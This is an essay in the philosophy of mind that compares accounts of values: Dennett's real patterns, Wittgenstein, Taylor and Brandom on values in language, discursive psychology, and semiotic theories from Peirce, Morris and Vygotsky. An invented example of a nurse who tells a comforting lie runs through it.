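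Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not replace preferences with brain processes. If a cat turns up in the kitchen while its owner is cooking, we explain its behaviour better by saying that it wants food and believes there is some there than by tracing its neurons. This explanation also lets us predict where the cat will go if it smells food in the living room.

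### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what its beliefs and desires make sensible. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains why successful prediction of this kind counts as evidence that beliefs and desires are real. Nothing can be predicted in a purely random world, so anyone who reliably predicts people this way must be exploiting some real order.

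Dennett makes the idea of a pattern precise with a picture of 900 dots. Listing every dot as black or white takes 900 bits. If the dots mostly form black bars, we can instead write "ten black, ten white, and so on", followed by a list of the stray dots. A pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

The nurse's record could be compressed in the same way. Suppose she has 1,000 chances in a year to mislead someone and takes 50 of them. Recording each occasion with one bit takes 1,000 bits. "She tells the truth, except on these 50 occasions" takes about 290, because there are about 2²⁸² ways to pick 50 occasions out of 1,000, and giving the number of exceptions takes about ten more bits. A colleague who says "she's honest" is giving this shorter description without the exceptions. If she had lied on about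 500 occasions in no particular order, no description would be much shorter than the full record.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that such a pattern must correspond to structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought", which we see only dimly through a person's errors and lapses. Dennett replies that many small processes can together produce an order that none of them contains. The shape of a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics, though the wing contains no representation of them. Similarly, the nurse's upbringing, her habits and her fear of being found out could together lead her to tell the truth without any single state that represents honesty. Dennett argues that Fodor's view goes far beyond the evidence, but does not claim to have refuted it. He also suspects that language makes mental states look more definite than they are, since a sentence like "I value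 honesty" is clear-cut even if the processes behind it are not.

Dennett denies that this leaves beliefs with no influence on behaviour. He asks how many people a "Free Lunch" sign would draw into a restaurant in New York compared with Tokyo. We can predict the difference much better from what passers-by would take the sign to mean than from its colour or lettering. He says that finding a predictive pattern like this amounts to finding a causal power. This notion of cause is looser than the one in Braddon-Mitchell's objection that a pattern cannot cause itself. A realist would say that the sign works only because it puts passers-by into a certain inner state.

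### How far two interpreters can disagree

Donald Davidson held that reasons cause actions, but he also thought that an interpreter can find a person's attitudes in her observable behaviour. He called this process radical interpretation. The interpreter starts out knowing nothing of the speaker's language or mind, and works out what her words mean at the same time as what she believes and wants. He can do this only if he assumes that she is largely rational. Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation could fit equally well, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same real temperature.

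Dennett thinks interpreters can disagree more seriously than this. In his example, Brown and Jones have each watched Ella and formed slightly different pictures of what she believes and wants. They usually make the same predictions, but now and then they bet against each other, sometimes about whether she will take her own life. Each can put his losses down to noise. If both do well over the long run, and neither could learn from any pattern in who wins, Dennett says no deeper fact makes one of them right.

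Brown might say that the nurse values honesty but that kindness sometimes overrides it. Jones might say that she values sparing people pain, and usually tells the truth because deceived people get hurt in the end. Both accounts fit the lie and the apology. When the next relative asks, Brown predicts that she will tell the truth, and Jones that she will say something comforting. One of them will be right, but a single case shows little. If their predictions proved equally accurate over several hundred relatives, Dennett would say that there was nothing more to find out about which of the two she really values, while a realist would insist that one of them could still be wrong.

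Dennett thinks some interpretations are better than others. Someone who says that the nurse enjoys deceiving people has to claim that she apologised to make her next lie more convincing, and will soon need another story to explain what she does after that. Often one interpretation improves on another. If nearly all of her 50 lies were to frightened relatives, "honest, except with frightened relatives" removes most of the exceptions and adds only a few words. A busy colleague might still prefer the simpler rule because it is quicker to use and rarely wrong. Ella is invented, and Dennett argues only that two rival interpretations of a person could remain equally good, without giving a real case.

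### Whether the pattern depends on the observer

An interpreter may choose between patterns, but only between patterns that work, so a value does not exist only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett attributes something like the eye-of-the-beholder view to Richard Rorty, who might say that people seem to predict one another successfully only because they all play the same game and encourage each other in it. In reply, Dennett points to astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate set of patterns. He says nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others. A doctor who relies on the nurse's word about a dose is making a bet that he could lose. The patterns in people's conduct were there before anyone noticed them, although creatures with other senses or interests might never see them.

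This is a good answer to Rorty, but observers also affect the result at an earlier stage. To compile the record of 1,000 occasions, somebody first had to sort the nurse's remarks into truthful and misleading ones, and it is not obvious where to put "he's comfortable", said of a dying man. Dennett himself points out that a striking pattern of dots can look random when someone rewrites the same data in another code. Brown and Jones also start from descriptions, since they try to fit together Ella's beliefs and desires, which are already interpretations of what she does. So whether the nurse's conduct shows a pattern of honesty is an objective question only once people have agreed how to describe her conduct.

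Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's account is and suggests a stricter test. Under this test, a system has a pattern to the extent that it is easy to interpret faithfully as having that pattern. In good cases, a short computer program could make the interpretation. The test would count against interpreting each of the nurse's lies as a special kind of honesty, because that would require a long list of special rules.

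A pattern can be well defined but useless. Dennett gives the example of his "lost sock center", the centre of a sphere defined by all the socks he has ever lost, which is as well defined as a centre of gravity. He thinks centres of gravity count as real because they help to describe real forces. By this standard honesty is a good candidate for being real, since people constantly need to know whose word they can rely on.

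The pattern views have more trouble explaining the nurse's own perspective. She told her colleague what she valued without reviewing her past conduct. Ryle thought that people learn about their own dispositions in much the same way as they learn about other people's. If so, her statement was a summary that an observant colleague might correct. Ryle may be right about vanity, which other people usually notice first. But Brown can treat her lie as noise, one of the 50 exceptions he had allowed for, and leave his description of her unchanged, while she treated it as something she had to put right.

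## Values as part of language and shared practice

On the practice view, the nurse had a lie to put right because valuing honesty means accepting a standard that her own acts can fail to meet. On this view, people have such standards only because they share a language, so values exist in shared, rule-governed uses of words and not in individual minds taken alone.

The strongest case for this view combines arguments from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein, Charles Taylor and Robert Brandom with research by discursive psychologists, who study what people do by talking. No single thinker has made the whole case. Wittgenstein and Taylor would not have put the conclusion quite this way, because Wittgenstein's argument was about sensations and Taylor thinks that some standards hold whatever anyone says.

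### Wittgenstein's diary

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether there could be a language whose words refer to things that only the speaker can know. A diary in code would not count, because someone could break the code. He imagines trying to record a sensation by writing "S" in a diary whenever he has it. He cannot explain "S" to anyone, so he concentrates on the sensation while he writes and supposes that this gives "S" a meaning.

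The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains what goes wrong when Wittgenstein's diarist, who has named a private sensation "S", writes "S" again. If he means whatever sensation he is having now, then any use that seems correct to him is correct, and calling it correct means nothing. If he means the sensation he named before, there must have been a definite link between sign and sensation for him to remember, and his only evidence for that link is his present impression. Wittgenstein compares relying on that impression to buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that its story is true. A better memory would not help, because concentrating on a sensation never set a standard that later uses of "S" could meet or miss.

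Applied to values, the argument runs as follows:

1. A word has a meaning only if using it correctly differs from merely seeming to oneself to use it correctly.
2. A word defined only by an inner item that nobody else could know about would allow no such difference.
3. "Honesty" has a meaning.
4. Therefore "honesty" does not get its meaning from an inner item of that kind.

Suppose the nurse feels a peculiar glow whenever she tells an unwelcome truth. A colleague who never feels it could use the word "honesty" just as well. Wittgenstein makes a similar point by supposing that the diarist's blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S". The sign is now useful whether or not the sensation was the same each time, but it means something like "my blood pressure is rising", which other people can check.

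Philosophers still dispute Wittgenstein's private language argument. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, gives three interpretations and thinks none succeeds, and Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, denies that the diary passage is cogent. Even if the argument works, it is about how words get their meanings. People use "infection" by public standards, yet the word refers to something inside the body. The state that realists call a value has causes and effects that other people can observe, so it is not private in Wittgenstein's sense. He therefore gives no reason to doubt that "honesty" can refer to something in the nurse, although he gives good reason to doubt that she learned the word's meaning by looking inward and naming what she found.

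### Taylor on cowardice and ice cream

Taylor distinguishes two ways of assessing one's own desires. In *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, Meijer (2018) illustrates them with a day at the beach. Someone who hesitates between vanilla and strawberry ice cream only has to decide which she feels like eating. Taylor calls this weak evaluation. If she then sees a child drowning, she regards the desire to save the child as worthier than her desire for ice cream, and would think badly of herself if she lacked it. Taylor calls this strong evaluation.

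The nurse could assess her wish to avoid the relative in either way. She might compare two discomforts, the strain of talking to him and the embarrassment of being caught hurrying past. Or she might judge the wish itself to be cowardly, in which case she could be ashamed of it even if nobody would see her hurry past. Taylor took the idea of assessing one's own desires from Frankfurt, but he asks whether a desire is worthy, not just whether the person wants to have it.

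To call a motive cowardly, a person must be able to contrast cowardice with courage, and also with related ideas such as tact and prudence. People learn these contrasts from other speakers. Taylor adds that people interpret themselves, and he argues in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* that their interpretations partly constitute what they interpret. Suppose the nurse first thinks of her lie as kind. A friend asks whom she was sparing, and the word "cowardly" occurs to her and seems right. She had been vaguely uneasy, but now she is ashamed, and she remembers how quickly she left the room. She was not ashamed until she found the word, so it did more than label her shame. But the word also had to be accurate, and "treacherous" would have been false.

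Taylor argues that strong values consist partly in seeing some motives as worthier than others, and that a person's ability to see them this way depends on the words she has. If so, finding new words for a value partly changes the value. According to a review of his book *The Language Animal* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he belongs to a tradition that holds that language makes new purposes and meanings possible, as well as serving purposes people already had.

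Even if words change a value, it is doubtful that they are therefore part of it. A doctor who tells an anxious patient that his blood pressure is high may raise it further, but her sentence is not part of his blood pressure. Taylor could reply that we can describe blood pressure without mentioning the sentence, whereas nobody can describe shame at being a coward without the idea of cowardice. That is a good reply, but a realist can accept it and say that the nurse's inner state represents the lie as cowardly, and that the nurse needed language to get into that state.

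Taylor also gives only limited support to the view that a community creates its values by talking. Meijer quotes him as saying that the standards involved in strong evaluation "stand independent of" our desires, inclinations and choices. For Taylor, someone searching for the right word is trying to get something right that neither she nor her community has decided. Owen Flanagan and Paul Johnston have offered possible counterexamples to his claim that a full human agent must make strong evaluations, and Laitinen tries to answer them in *Human agents as strong evaluators*.

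### Brandom and the nurse's reasoning

In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom identifies the content of a claim with its role in reasoning, roughly what supports it and what follows from it. Someone who says that a patient has sepsis has to accept that he is seriously ill, and others can ask how she knows. In Brandom's terms, she has undertaken a commitment, and she is entitled to it if she can give good reasons.

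People can treat actions as conclusions in much the same way. A nurse who values honesty might reason like this:

- The relative has asked me whether the patient will recover.
- The patient will probably die.
- If I say "he will be fine", I will mislead the relative.
- So I shall not say "he will be fine".

On Brandom's view, a person's reasoning about what to do need not mention what she wants or values, because valuing honesty consists in treating inferences that lead to honest action as good ones. When she says "I value honesty", she puts that endorsement into words. *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning* explains the idea by comparison with the conditional. Before people have a word for "if", they can treat an inference as good but cannot say that it is good. Value words likewise let people say that an inference ending in action is good.

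The nurse's inference does not need "I want to be honest" as a further premise. If every inference needed a premise to approve it, the longer inference would need one too, and nobody would ever reach a conclusion, so at some point the nurse has to draw the conclusion without one. New information can also undo this kind of inference. If she learned that the shock might kill the relative, she could lie to him and still value honesty, much as Albert says that people who prize truth applaud a life-saving lie.

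The view accounts for the apology particularly well. A colleague who heard the nurse's statement and then her lie could ask her to explain herself. She might offer a justification or admit that she has none, as she does when she apologises. Ryle and Dennett can say that an honest person tends to apologise, but it is harder for them to say that she owes anyone an apology.

Brandom also holds that people can give reasons for actions only if they already give and ask for reasons for claims. If valuing honesty means endorsing inferences for which others can demand reasons, then only people who take part in this practice can value honesty.

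Critics ask what makes it true that the nurse is bound by the commitment. Brandom answers that she and her peers treat her as bound. If this only means that they tend to reproach her, then her value is one more pattern of behaviour, spread over several people. If it means that they are right to reproach her, the explanation assumes the kind of standard it was supposed to explain. One defence is that no verdict is final, because anyone who reproaches the nurse can also be asked for reasons. This describes real arguments well, but it does not really remove the circularity.

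Brandom's view also doesn't explain how endorsing an inference affects what the nurse does, as it must. Whatever in her has this effect could be the inner state that realists describe, or a disposition. Brandom may be right about what makes it a commitment to honesty and still need such a state or disposition to explain why she acts on it.

### A pupil's answers about exams

Discursive psychologists reach a more radical conclusion by studying recordings of conversations. They find that a speaker's evaluation of a thing changes according to whether she is explaining, criticising or agreeing with someone. They argue that it would stay much the same if people carried fixed evaluations from one conversation to the next, and they infer that evaluations are things people do in talk. Potter (1998), in *Discursive Social Psychology*, says that attitudes are "performed rather than preformed". He thinks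 psychologists should explain evaluations by what speakers are doing and by the phrases and arguments their culture supplies, though he does not deny that something goes on in people's heads.

In *Fragmented ideologies*, Potter and Wetherell (1989) used 65 open-ended 1984 interviews with white New Zealanders. Most of the adults were professionals, and some interviewees were pupils in their last year of school. Educational inequality came up in 54 interviews, and 28 of these also covered "positive discrimination", meaning programmes that give Maori and other minority students extra support, such as reserved university places. Ten people mostly approved of such programmes, thirteen mostly disapproved and five expressed both views. Potter and Wetherell analysed the eighteen who voiced disapproval.

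They looked most closely at a 17-year-old they call Pratt. When the interviewer asked why so few Maori reached university, she first joked that they couldn't afford it. She then said that her own people, not Maori elders, set the exams, and set them to their own standards. She added that Maori pupils thought differently and had more trouble expressing themselves in English. When the interviewer asked about reserved places, Pratt said they might sound very nice but would cause disharmony, and that whoever came top should get in.

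Her last remark makes sense only if exams measure ability fairly, which she had just given reasons to doubt. Potter and Wetherell attribute the change to her two tasks, explaining inequality and criticising reserved places. The point about who sets the exams helps to explain inequality, but it would be a poor argument against reserved places, because other interviewees used similar points to defend them. The ideal of merit suited her criticism much better. It was one of two stock themes that the researchers found across the interviews, the other being that New Zealanders should all be one people. Speakers also used both themes to defend positive discrimination, so neither theme led to only one conclusion.

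This passage is weaker evidence against inner values than it looks. Pratt never called the exams unfair. Her account of how exams work changed, but her respect for merit could have been the same throughout. She may have failed to connect two of her opinions, as people often do. Potter describes another study, by Burningham, in which one person opposed road schemes because they destroy the countryside, but elsewhere in the same interview favoured them because engineers can build them without damaging the environment. Here too, the speaker's view of roads varies, but both remarks are based on concern for the environment.

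The studies also don't show how often this happens. Potter says researchers wanted to document variability, not to measure its extent. He and Wetherell chose Pratt's answers partly because they were brief, though the answers were also broadly typical. The findings still count against the idea that people read their opinions off a fixed inner list.

There is firmer evidence that people adapt their evaluations to the person they are talking to. The conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz, whose work Potter describes, collected many cases of someone calling a thing good or bad, and the other person nearly always gave an assessment too. Those who agreed did so quickly and in stronger terms, calling a "beautiful" day "gorgeous", while those who disagreed hesitated and often began by agreeing. Listeners often took silence as disagreement. If the nurse's colleague had started by saying how much honesty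 matters on a ward, the nurse's "oh, more than anything" might have been partly a way of agreeing, though it could still have been true.

### Expressivists start from the attitude

Expressivists also study value language, but they explain it by the states of mind it expresses. A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that "you acted wrongly in stealing that money" adds no fact to "you stole that money". The word "wrongly" shows the speaker's disapproval, as a tone of horror would. The speaker expresses disapproval without reporting it, just as a groan expresses pain without reporting it. Later expressivists gave more elaborate accounts of the attitude expressed. Allan Gibbard, for example, described it first as accepting norms and later as making plans.

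Expressivists think the nurse already has some attitude towards honesty, which she expresses by saying "honesty matters". An expressivist can therefore be a realist about held values, even though most expressivists deny that value judgements describe facts about what is good. On the practice view, the commitments the nurse makes by speaking help to make her attitude a value.

Expressivism explains why we expect someone who sincerely says that honesty matters to act on it. It has more trouble explaining how moral arguments work. A nurse can say "if lying to relatives is wrong, then getting a student to do it is wrong" without expressing disapproval of either. Yet if she also thinks that lying to relatives is wrong, it follows that getting a student to do it is wrong. Geach raised this difficulty in the 1960s, and expressivists are still working on replies. Brandom avoids it because he starts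 from inferences. Ordinary usage is also a problem for the simplest versions of expressivism. Potter points out that someone can call *Independence Day* a bad film and still like it. Other people can dispute "bad" by giving reasons, but it would be odd to tell that person that they are mistaken about liking it.

### Secret values, dissent and hypocrisy

A civil servant under a dictatorship might value free speech but never tell anyone, so nobody would treat him as committed to it. If having a value were only a status that other people confer, he would not have this one, which is hard to believe. Defenders of the practice view can reply that to have the value he needs only words that others could understand, and he has those. Interpreters of Wittgenstein disagree about a similar question. Saul Kripke reads him as saying that a person means something by a word only if an actual community accepts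 her use of it. On the interpretation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours, others need only be able to share the language, so even a Robinson Crusoe isolated from birth might invent a language.

The weaker requirement is much more plausible, but it concedes a lot. Every official in the ministry has the same words, but only this man values free speech, so the difference must lie in him. A person who has a value without ever putting it into words, even silently, is less of a problem for Brandom, because people can treat an inference as good before they can say that it is. Infants, and adults who have lost their language through brain damage, are a more serious test.

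The practice view handles dissent well, provided that it doesn't treat the majority as the final judge. Dissent does seem to refute any view on which the community decides what its members value, but the practice view requires people only to share standards for using a word such as "honesty", not to agree about whom to deceive. A nurse who refuses to lie in a hospital where everyone else lies isn't misusing the word. She can criticise her colleagues in terms they understand, perhaps by pointing out that they would object to a doctor who misled them. In *Facts norms and normative facts*, Brandom defends the objectivity of such standards partly by distinguishing between undertaking a commitment and attributing one to somebody else. Each person judges from her own position what the others are committed to, so a majority can think that the nurse is wrong without making her wrong.

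This account explains hypocrisy less well. Take a hospital manager who praises honesty in every speech but falsifies the waiting times. Brandom can explain why the manager's staff may hold his speeches against him, since he publicly committed himself to honesty and broke that commitment. But most people would add that he never valued honesty. They would not say this of a weak-willed manager who made the same speeches, told the same lies and hated himself for it. To tell the two apart, we need to know what each man privately feels, or what he would do if he were under less pressure to lie.

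Accusations of hypocrisy pose a particular problem for discursive psychologists. Potter insists that he is not describing impression management, in which people adjust how they express an attitude they really have. He thinks there need be no such attitude behind the talk. He can study how staff accuse a manager of hypocrisy and how the manager defends himself, but the accusation seems to depend on a difference between what the manager says and what he cares about.

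### Hodges on what speakers already need

The psychologist Bert Hodges reverses the practice view, because he thinks speaking already depends on values. In his values-realizing theory, values are requirements of an activity that apply to everyone and everything involved in it, rather than preferences in people's heads or products of language. Driving requires safety, speed and accuracy, among other things, whether or not the driver cares about them. These values have no fixed ranking, so a skilled driver keeps adjusting the balance between them.

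In one of his experiments, observers saw only moving dots that marked the joints of a walker's body, and did not know that she was carrying anything. They judged her movements more careful when she was carrying a child than when she was carrying groceries, but only when the route demanded great care, such as one with uneven steps separated by gaps. On those routes, observers could see the walker's care without anyone saying anything.

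Hodges thinks that people in conversation also face demands, including truth, trust and clarity. He applies this to Solomon Asch's experiments, in which a unanimous group repeatedly gave false answers to simple factual questions. Participants contradicted the group about two-thirds of the time, and psychologists usually cite the other third as evidence of conformity. Hodges suggests that people who sometimes went along with the group were balancing truth against trust and solidarity. This is possible, but fear of looking foolish would explain the same answers.

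If Hodges is right that nobody can converse without some regard for truth and trust, then language cannot be the source of all values. He draws support from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that human languages became possible only after our ancestors became unusually cooperative. Wittgenstein would accept part of this, since he thought that language rests on reactions people share before they can speak. Unlike most cats, for example, most children look where someone points.

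But Hodges means something different by "value". He complains that other psychologists confuse values with valuation, which is close to what they mean by the values a person holds. By his definition, even bacteria realise values. Conversation may depend on truthfulness without every speaker caring about it, and a liar who cares nothing for truth can exploit that dependence as long as most other people are truthful. So Hodges does not show that every speaker already values honesty, though he does make it hard to believe that people had to name trust before they could depend on it.

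## Values as signs

Semioticians count gestures, rituals and objects as signs along with words, so they would say that the walker in Hodges's experiment gave signs of her care by the way she moved. Semioticon's *Dewey, John* gives two of Dewey's examples: a stone that people treat as a monument and a flame that stands for the enduring life of a household. A nurse who sits down before she answers a patient's relative lets him know that the news is serious.

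The practice view, which draws on Wittgenstein and Taylor, ties values to shared uses of language. If semioticians are right, people can also learn, show and share values through nonverbal signs such as a bowed head or a drawn curtain.

### Peirce's sign, object and interpretant

*A Perfusion of Signs* quotes the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who defined a sign as "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". Suppose the relative's hands are shaking when he speaks to the nurse. The shaking is the sign, his fear is its object, and its effect on her is what Peirce called the interpretant. The interpretant might be her thought that he is afraid. This thought is also a sign, and it may lead to another thought, that he wants reassurance. Petrilli (2023) points out in *Meaning, Significance and Values II* that Peirce wrote in a 1904 letter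 that an interpretant could also be an action, an experience or just a feeling. In this case, the interpretant might be the nurse lowering her voice.

Peirce asked what would count as finally understanding a sign, since one thought can always lead to another. His answer was a habit, which he called the "essence of the logical interpretant". Someone who understands honesty can define the word and is also ready to act in certain ways if a colleague misreports a dose or a friend asks for a frank opinion.

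These habits resemble Ryle's dispositions, but Peirce thought people could form them in imagination. He recalled that his mother once spilled burning spirits on her skirt, and his young brother Herbert smothered the flames with a rug before anyone else had time to think. Herbert explained that he had often imagined what to do in such an emergency. The nurse could prepare for the next relative in the same way. This would help explain how a friend's argument can change what she does before anything has rewarded the change.

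The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, the other founder of modern sign theory, used "value" in a different sense, to mean a word's place among the other words of its language. The French *mouton* can refer to the same animal as the English "sheep", but it has a different value because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. Similarly, *hozoni* has a different value from "good" because it covers what English speakers divide among several words. We cannot infer from this difference in vocabulary what Navajo speakers treat as important.

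### Morris on signs and action

Charles Morris (1901–1979) tried to combine the theory of signs with behaviourism. According to *Charles Morris* (Halton, 1992), he studied at the University of Chicago under the philosopher George Herbert Mead and later edited Mead's lectures. In *Signification and Significance*, Morris (1967) used Mead's theory of action to explain two things that people call "meaning". Someone who asks about the meaning of life may want to know what the word "life" signifies or what makes living worthwhile. Morris called the first "signification" and the second "significance".

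Mead divided an act into four stages: having an impulse, perceiving something relevant to it, handling that thing and getting satisfaction from it. A thirsty person, for example, sees a glass of water, picks it up and drinks. Morris matched each of the last three stages with a different kind of sign.

| Stage of the act | Kind of sign | What the sign does | Example on a ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Designative | Describes the situation | "The treatment has stopped working" |
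| Manipulation | Prescriptive | Directs what to do about it | "Take the family somewhere private" |
| Consummation | Appraisive | Marks something as better or worse | "That was an honest answer" |

He also matched each stage with a broad kind of value. Detachment helps a person take in a situation, dominance helps her change it, and dependence lets her receive what it offers.

A single sentence can do several of these jobs. "That was an honest answer" praises the answer and also describes it, so the sentence would be false if the answer had been a lie. *The Scientific Study of Values and Contemporary Civilization* (Kluckhohn, 1958) credits Morris with showing that statements of fact, wishes and appraisals differ only in how much of each element they contain. Kluckhohn used this to argue that scientists could study values by much the same methods as other facts about people.

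In *Signs, Language, and Behavior* (1946), Morris had worked out what makes something a sign. In one of his examples, a driver hears that a landslide has blocked the road ahead and turns off before he can see it. The words control his behaviour much as the sight of the landslide would. Morris calls the driver's disposition to avoid the landslide the interpretant. The words signify a landslide even if there isn't one, but denote one only if there is. "He will be fine" likewise signified a recovery to the relative, although no recovery was coming. Morris added that someone who uses false signs to influence people must choose signs those people consider reliable. The nurse's lie could comfort the relative because he assumed nurses usually tell the truth.

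By Morris's test, a sign is appraisive for someone if it disposes her to favour or avoid something. He denied that it must also express an emotion, and pointed out that a reader can correctly understand a poem in praise of dogs without liking dogs. But if the reader can understand the praise and remain indifferent to dogs, then understanding an appraisal does not require a disposition to favour the thing praised, which is a problem for the test. Similarly, a hospital manager who cares nothing for honesty understands the word "honesty" as well as his staff do. Morris could reply that the word still slightly disposes the manager to favour honesty but his other interests outweigh this, though that would be difficult to check.

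Dewey accused Morris of inverting Peirce's theory by replacing the interpretant, which is an effect, with an interpreter, who is a person. Morris answered that he had not set out to represent Peirce. His later example of bees distinguishes the two. The bees that respond to a dance about food are interpreters, and their disposition to respond is the interpretant. Rochberg-Halton and McMurtrey (1983), in *The Foundations of Modern Semiotic*, argue more broadly that Morris used Peirce's vocabulary while reintroducing the direct, individual knowledge that Peirce had rejected. They may be right about Peirce, but a theory of values can depart from him without being wrong.

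### Operative, conceived and object values

Morris thought people use "value" for three different things. An operative value is a preference that a person or animal shows in its actual choices. A conceived value is a preference for something that a sign represents, as when someone thinks about a way of living and favours it. An object value is whatever would serve some need or purpose, whether or not anyone prefers it.

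The nurse has a conceived value of honesty, which she expressed to her colleague. Her operative values are more mixed, since she usually tells the truth but tends to comfort frightened relatives. The object value depends on what the relative needs. If he has only a few days to say goodbye, the truth may serve him best even though he does not want to hear it and she does not want to tell him. Object values therefore mostly concern what is good for someone, while conceived and operative values mostly concern what people value.

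On this account, the lie shows a gap between what the nurse conceives as better and what she tends to do under pressure. Her apology suggests that the conceived value also influences her conduct, at least when she has had time to think. The distinction also fits Rafael, for whom football is an operative value although he calls following it a waste of time. For the unwilling addict, the drug is an operative value and a life without it is a conceived one.

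Morris's distinction between conceived and operative values is a clear improvement on Skinner's theory, which had one word for both of the addict's preferences. Morris also allows any sign to serve the purpose that Hayes reserved for words, so a person could hold a conceived value through an image or a ritual. However, he only names the gap between the two kinds of value. We can't use his classification to predict what the nurse will tell the next relative, because it doesn't specify when her thoughts about honesty will determine what she says.

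### The "Ways to Live" surveys

In *Varieties of Human Value* (1956), Morris measured conceived values by asking people to read thirteen short descriptions of ways to live and rate how much they liked each one on a scale from 1 to 7. The ways included preserving the best that humanity has achieved, constantly mastering changing conditions, and waiting in quiet receptivity. His respondents were college students in several countries, including the United States, Canada, Norway, India and China.

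He then used factor analysis, which finds a few dimensions, or factors, that account for the correlations among many ratings. He found five factors, which he named social restraint and self-control, enjoyment and progress in action, withdrawal and self-sufficiency, receptivity and sympathetic concern, and self-indulgence. Students who liked one description that scored high on a factor tended to like others that scored high on it.

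Each description sketches a whole life, so it gives respondents more to react to than a single word such as "freedom" would, but a student who dislikes one sentence may give the whole description a low rating. College students are also a narrow group in any country, and were more so in the 1950s. The five factors, like Schwartz's circle, describe only differences between people. Above all, the ratings show what students liked the thought of, which by Morris's own distinction may differ greatly from how they lived.

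Kilby later used a revised questionnaire with 32 statements in *Values of Indian, American, and Japanese university students*. One of his aims was to compare the values students experienced personally with those implicit in their cultures. Morris's three terms do not capture this contrast, because a person can conceive of a value as her society's without favouring it herself.

### From a parent's reproach to a sense of decency

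Morris's surveys provide little evidence about how people come to hold conceived values. The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) proposed an explanation of how signs come to direct the behaviour of the person who uses them. He argued that every higher mental function appears twice in a child's development, first between people and then within the child. At first, a baby reaches for a distant toy only to grab it. Because her mother treats the reaching as a request and fetches the toy, the baby starts to reach as a signal to her mother, and the reaching becomes pointing. Vygotsky thought that children later direct their own behaviour with words that adults first used to direct them.

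The psychologist Jaan Valsiner extended this approach to values. In his view, people can generalise from particular feelings until a sign no longer refers to any one kind of event and instead colours everything they experience. Someone who drops a precious vase may first regret breaking it, then think "I'm always so clumsy", and finally feel a general sense of loss with no definite cause. Valsiner calls such signs hypergeneralised and counts values among them. People live by their values but find them very hard to define.

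Suppose the nurse, at age four, laughs at a boy who has wet himself. Her father frowns, takes her hand and says, "We don't laugh at people who are upset." She stops. The frown, the hand and the words are signs, and at this stage her father uses them to control what she does.

A few weeks later, she is about to laugh at a girl who has fallen over. Her father is not there, but she says "we don't laugh" aloud and goes to help. She has begun to use his sign on herself. By age eight she no longer needs to say it aloud. Morris described the same change in the driver who silently repeats the directions he has heard. The driver's inner sign has a social origin, but he uses it alone.

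Meanwhile, other adults reproach her for reading her sister's diary, staring at a man with a scarred face and boasting to a child she has just beaten at chess. These acts look quite different, but she comes to feel the same way about all of them, and at some point she hears someone call such behaviour "not decent". Twenty years later, two colleagues joke about a patient's smell just outside his door, and it feels wrong to her before she thinks of any word for it. If they asked her to define decency, she would probably give examples. Her sense of decency also shows in things she would never think to mention, such as how quietly she closes his door.

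This story is invented, and operant conditioning could explain its beginning, since the father's frown may simply punish the girl for laughing. The semiotic account explains the story better once the girl uses his words on herself, because they let her stop herself in new situations, even when nobody who might punish her is present. In *Social-ecological semiotics and the complex organization of psyche, language, and culture*, Rutherford and Tuntivivat describe signs as both constraining and enhancing what happens between people and within them. The father's words first stop the girl from laughing and later help her notice when someone is upset.

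Vygotsky had some evidence that children use speech to influence their own behaviour. When he and his colleagues made a task harder, for example by leaving out a pencil that a child needed for drawing, children talked to themselves nearly twice as much. This shows that children use speech to deal with practical difficulties, but not that they form values such as decency in the same way. The account also has to allow for children who hear a reproach and reject it. Valsiner says that children do not copy the messages they receive but rebuild them, each in their own way. He is surely right, since brothers and sisters often grow up with different values, but this makes his theory harder to test, because almost any adult's values could be explained as a rebuilt version of the same reproach.

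### Whether anything fails to be a sign

A critic may say that "sign" has become too broad to explain anything. Rochberg-Halton and McMurtrey complain that students of signs disagree even about what a sign is. *Outlines of a Psychoanalytically Informed Cultural Psychology* counts words, images, ideas, objects and actions as signs when they stand for something else. A doctor may interpret a spot on the skin as a symptom of liver disease, but Petrilli goes further and holds that the spot is already the body's interpretation of whatever is disturbing it. If even a spot on the skin counts as an interpretation, calling a value such as honesty a sign tells us very little about it.

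A broad term can still be useful if people can tell when it applies. Morris saw that "sign" could become too broad, so he limited its use. He wrote that a person who reaches for a glass of water is just responding to the glass, which becomes a sign only if it prepares her to act towards something else, for example by showing her the kindness of whoever filled it. Under this rule, a drawn curtain is a sign to the nurse if seeing it makes her lower her voice because someone may be dying behind it.

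The objection is stronger against Valsiner. A frown stands for a father's disapproval, but it is unclear what an adult's whole sense of decency stands for. It could stand for all the occasions when people reproached her, for a way of living, or perhaps for nothing in particular. If it stands for nothing, it isn't a sign by Peirce's definition, and "feeling" or "outlook" would describe it better. Because such values are hard to define, it is also hard to establish, except from behaviour, that two people share one or that someone has one at all. Valsiner's theory predicts that people will often sense that an act is indecent before they can say why, but Ryle would expect the same of a disposition, and a realist would expect it of an inner state.

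### Whether an internalised sign is a mental state

Realists about values can claim the nurse's sense of decency as an example of their view. Her upbringing caused this inner state, which makes her notice the joke in the corridor, feel uneasy and close the door. Functionalists require nothing more for a state to count as a value. Calling the state an internalised sign describes where it came from, but it is still a state of mind.

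The objection is correct, but Vygotsky would have had no reason to reject it, since he was trying to explain how mental functions develop. Morris preferred to avoid mental terms but did not consider them meaningless. He accepted that people can observe their own thoughts and feelings in a way that others cannot, and thought that words such as "disposition" would serve science better than words such as "idea". He even suggested that it might be fruitful to call any interpretant an idea. The objection therefore refutes any proposal to replace inner states with signs, but neither Vygotsky nor Morris needed to make one.

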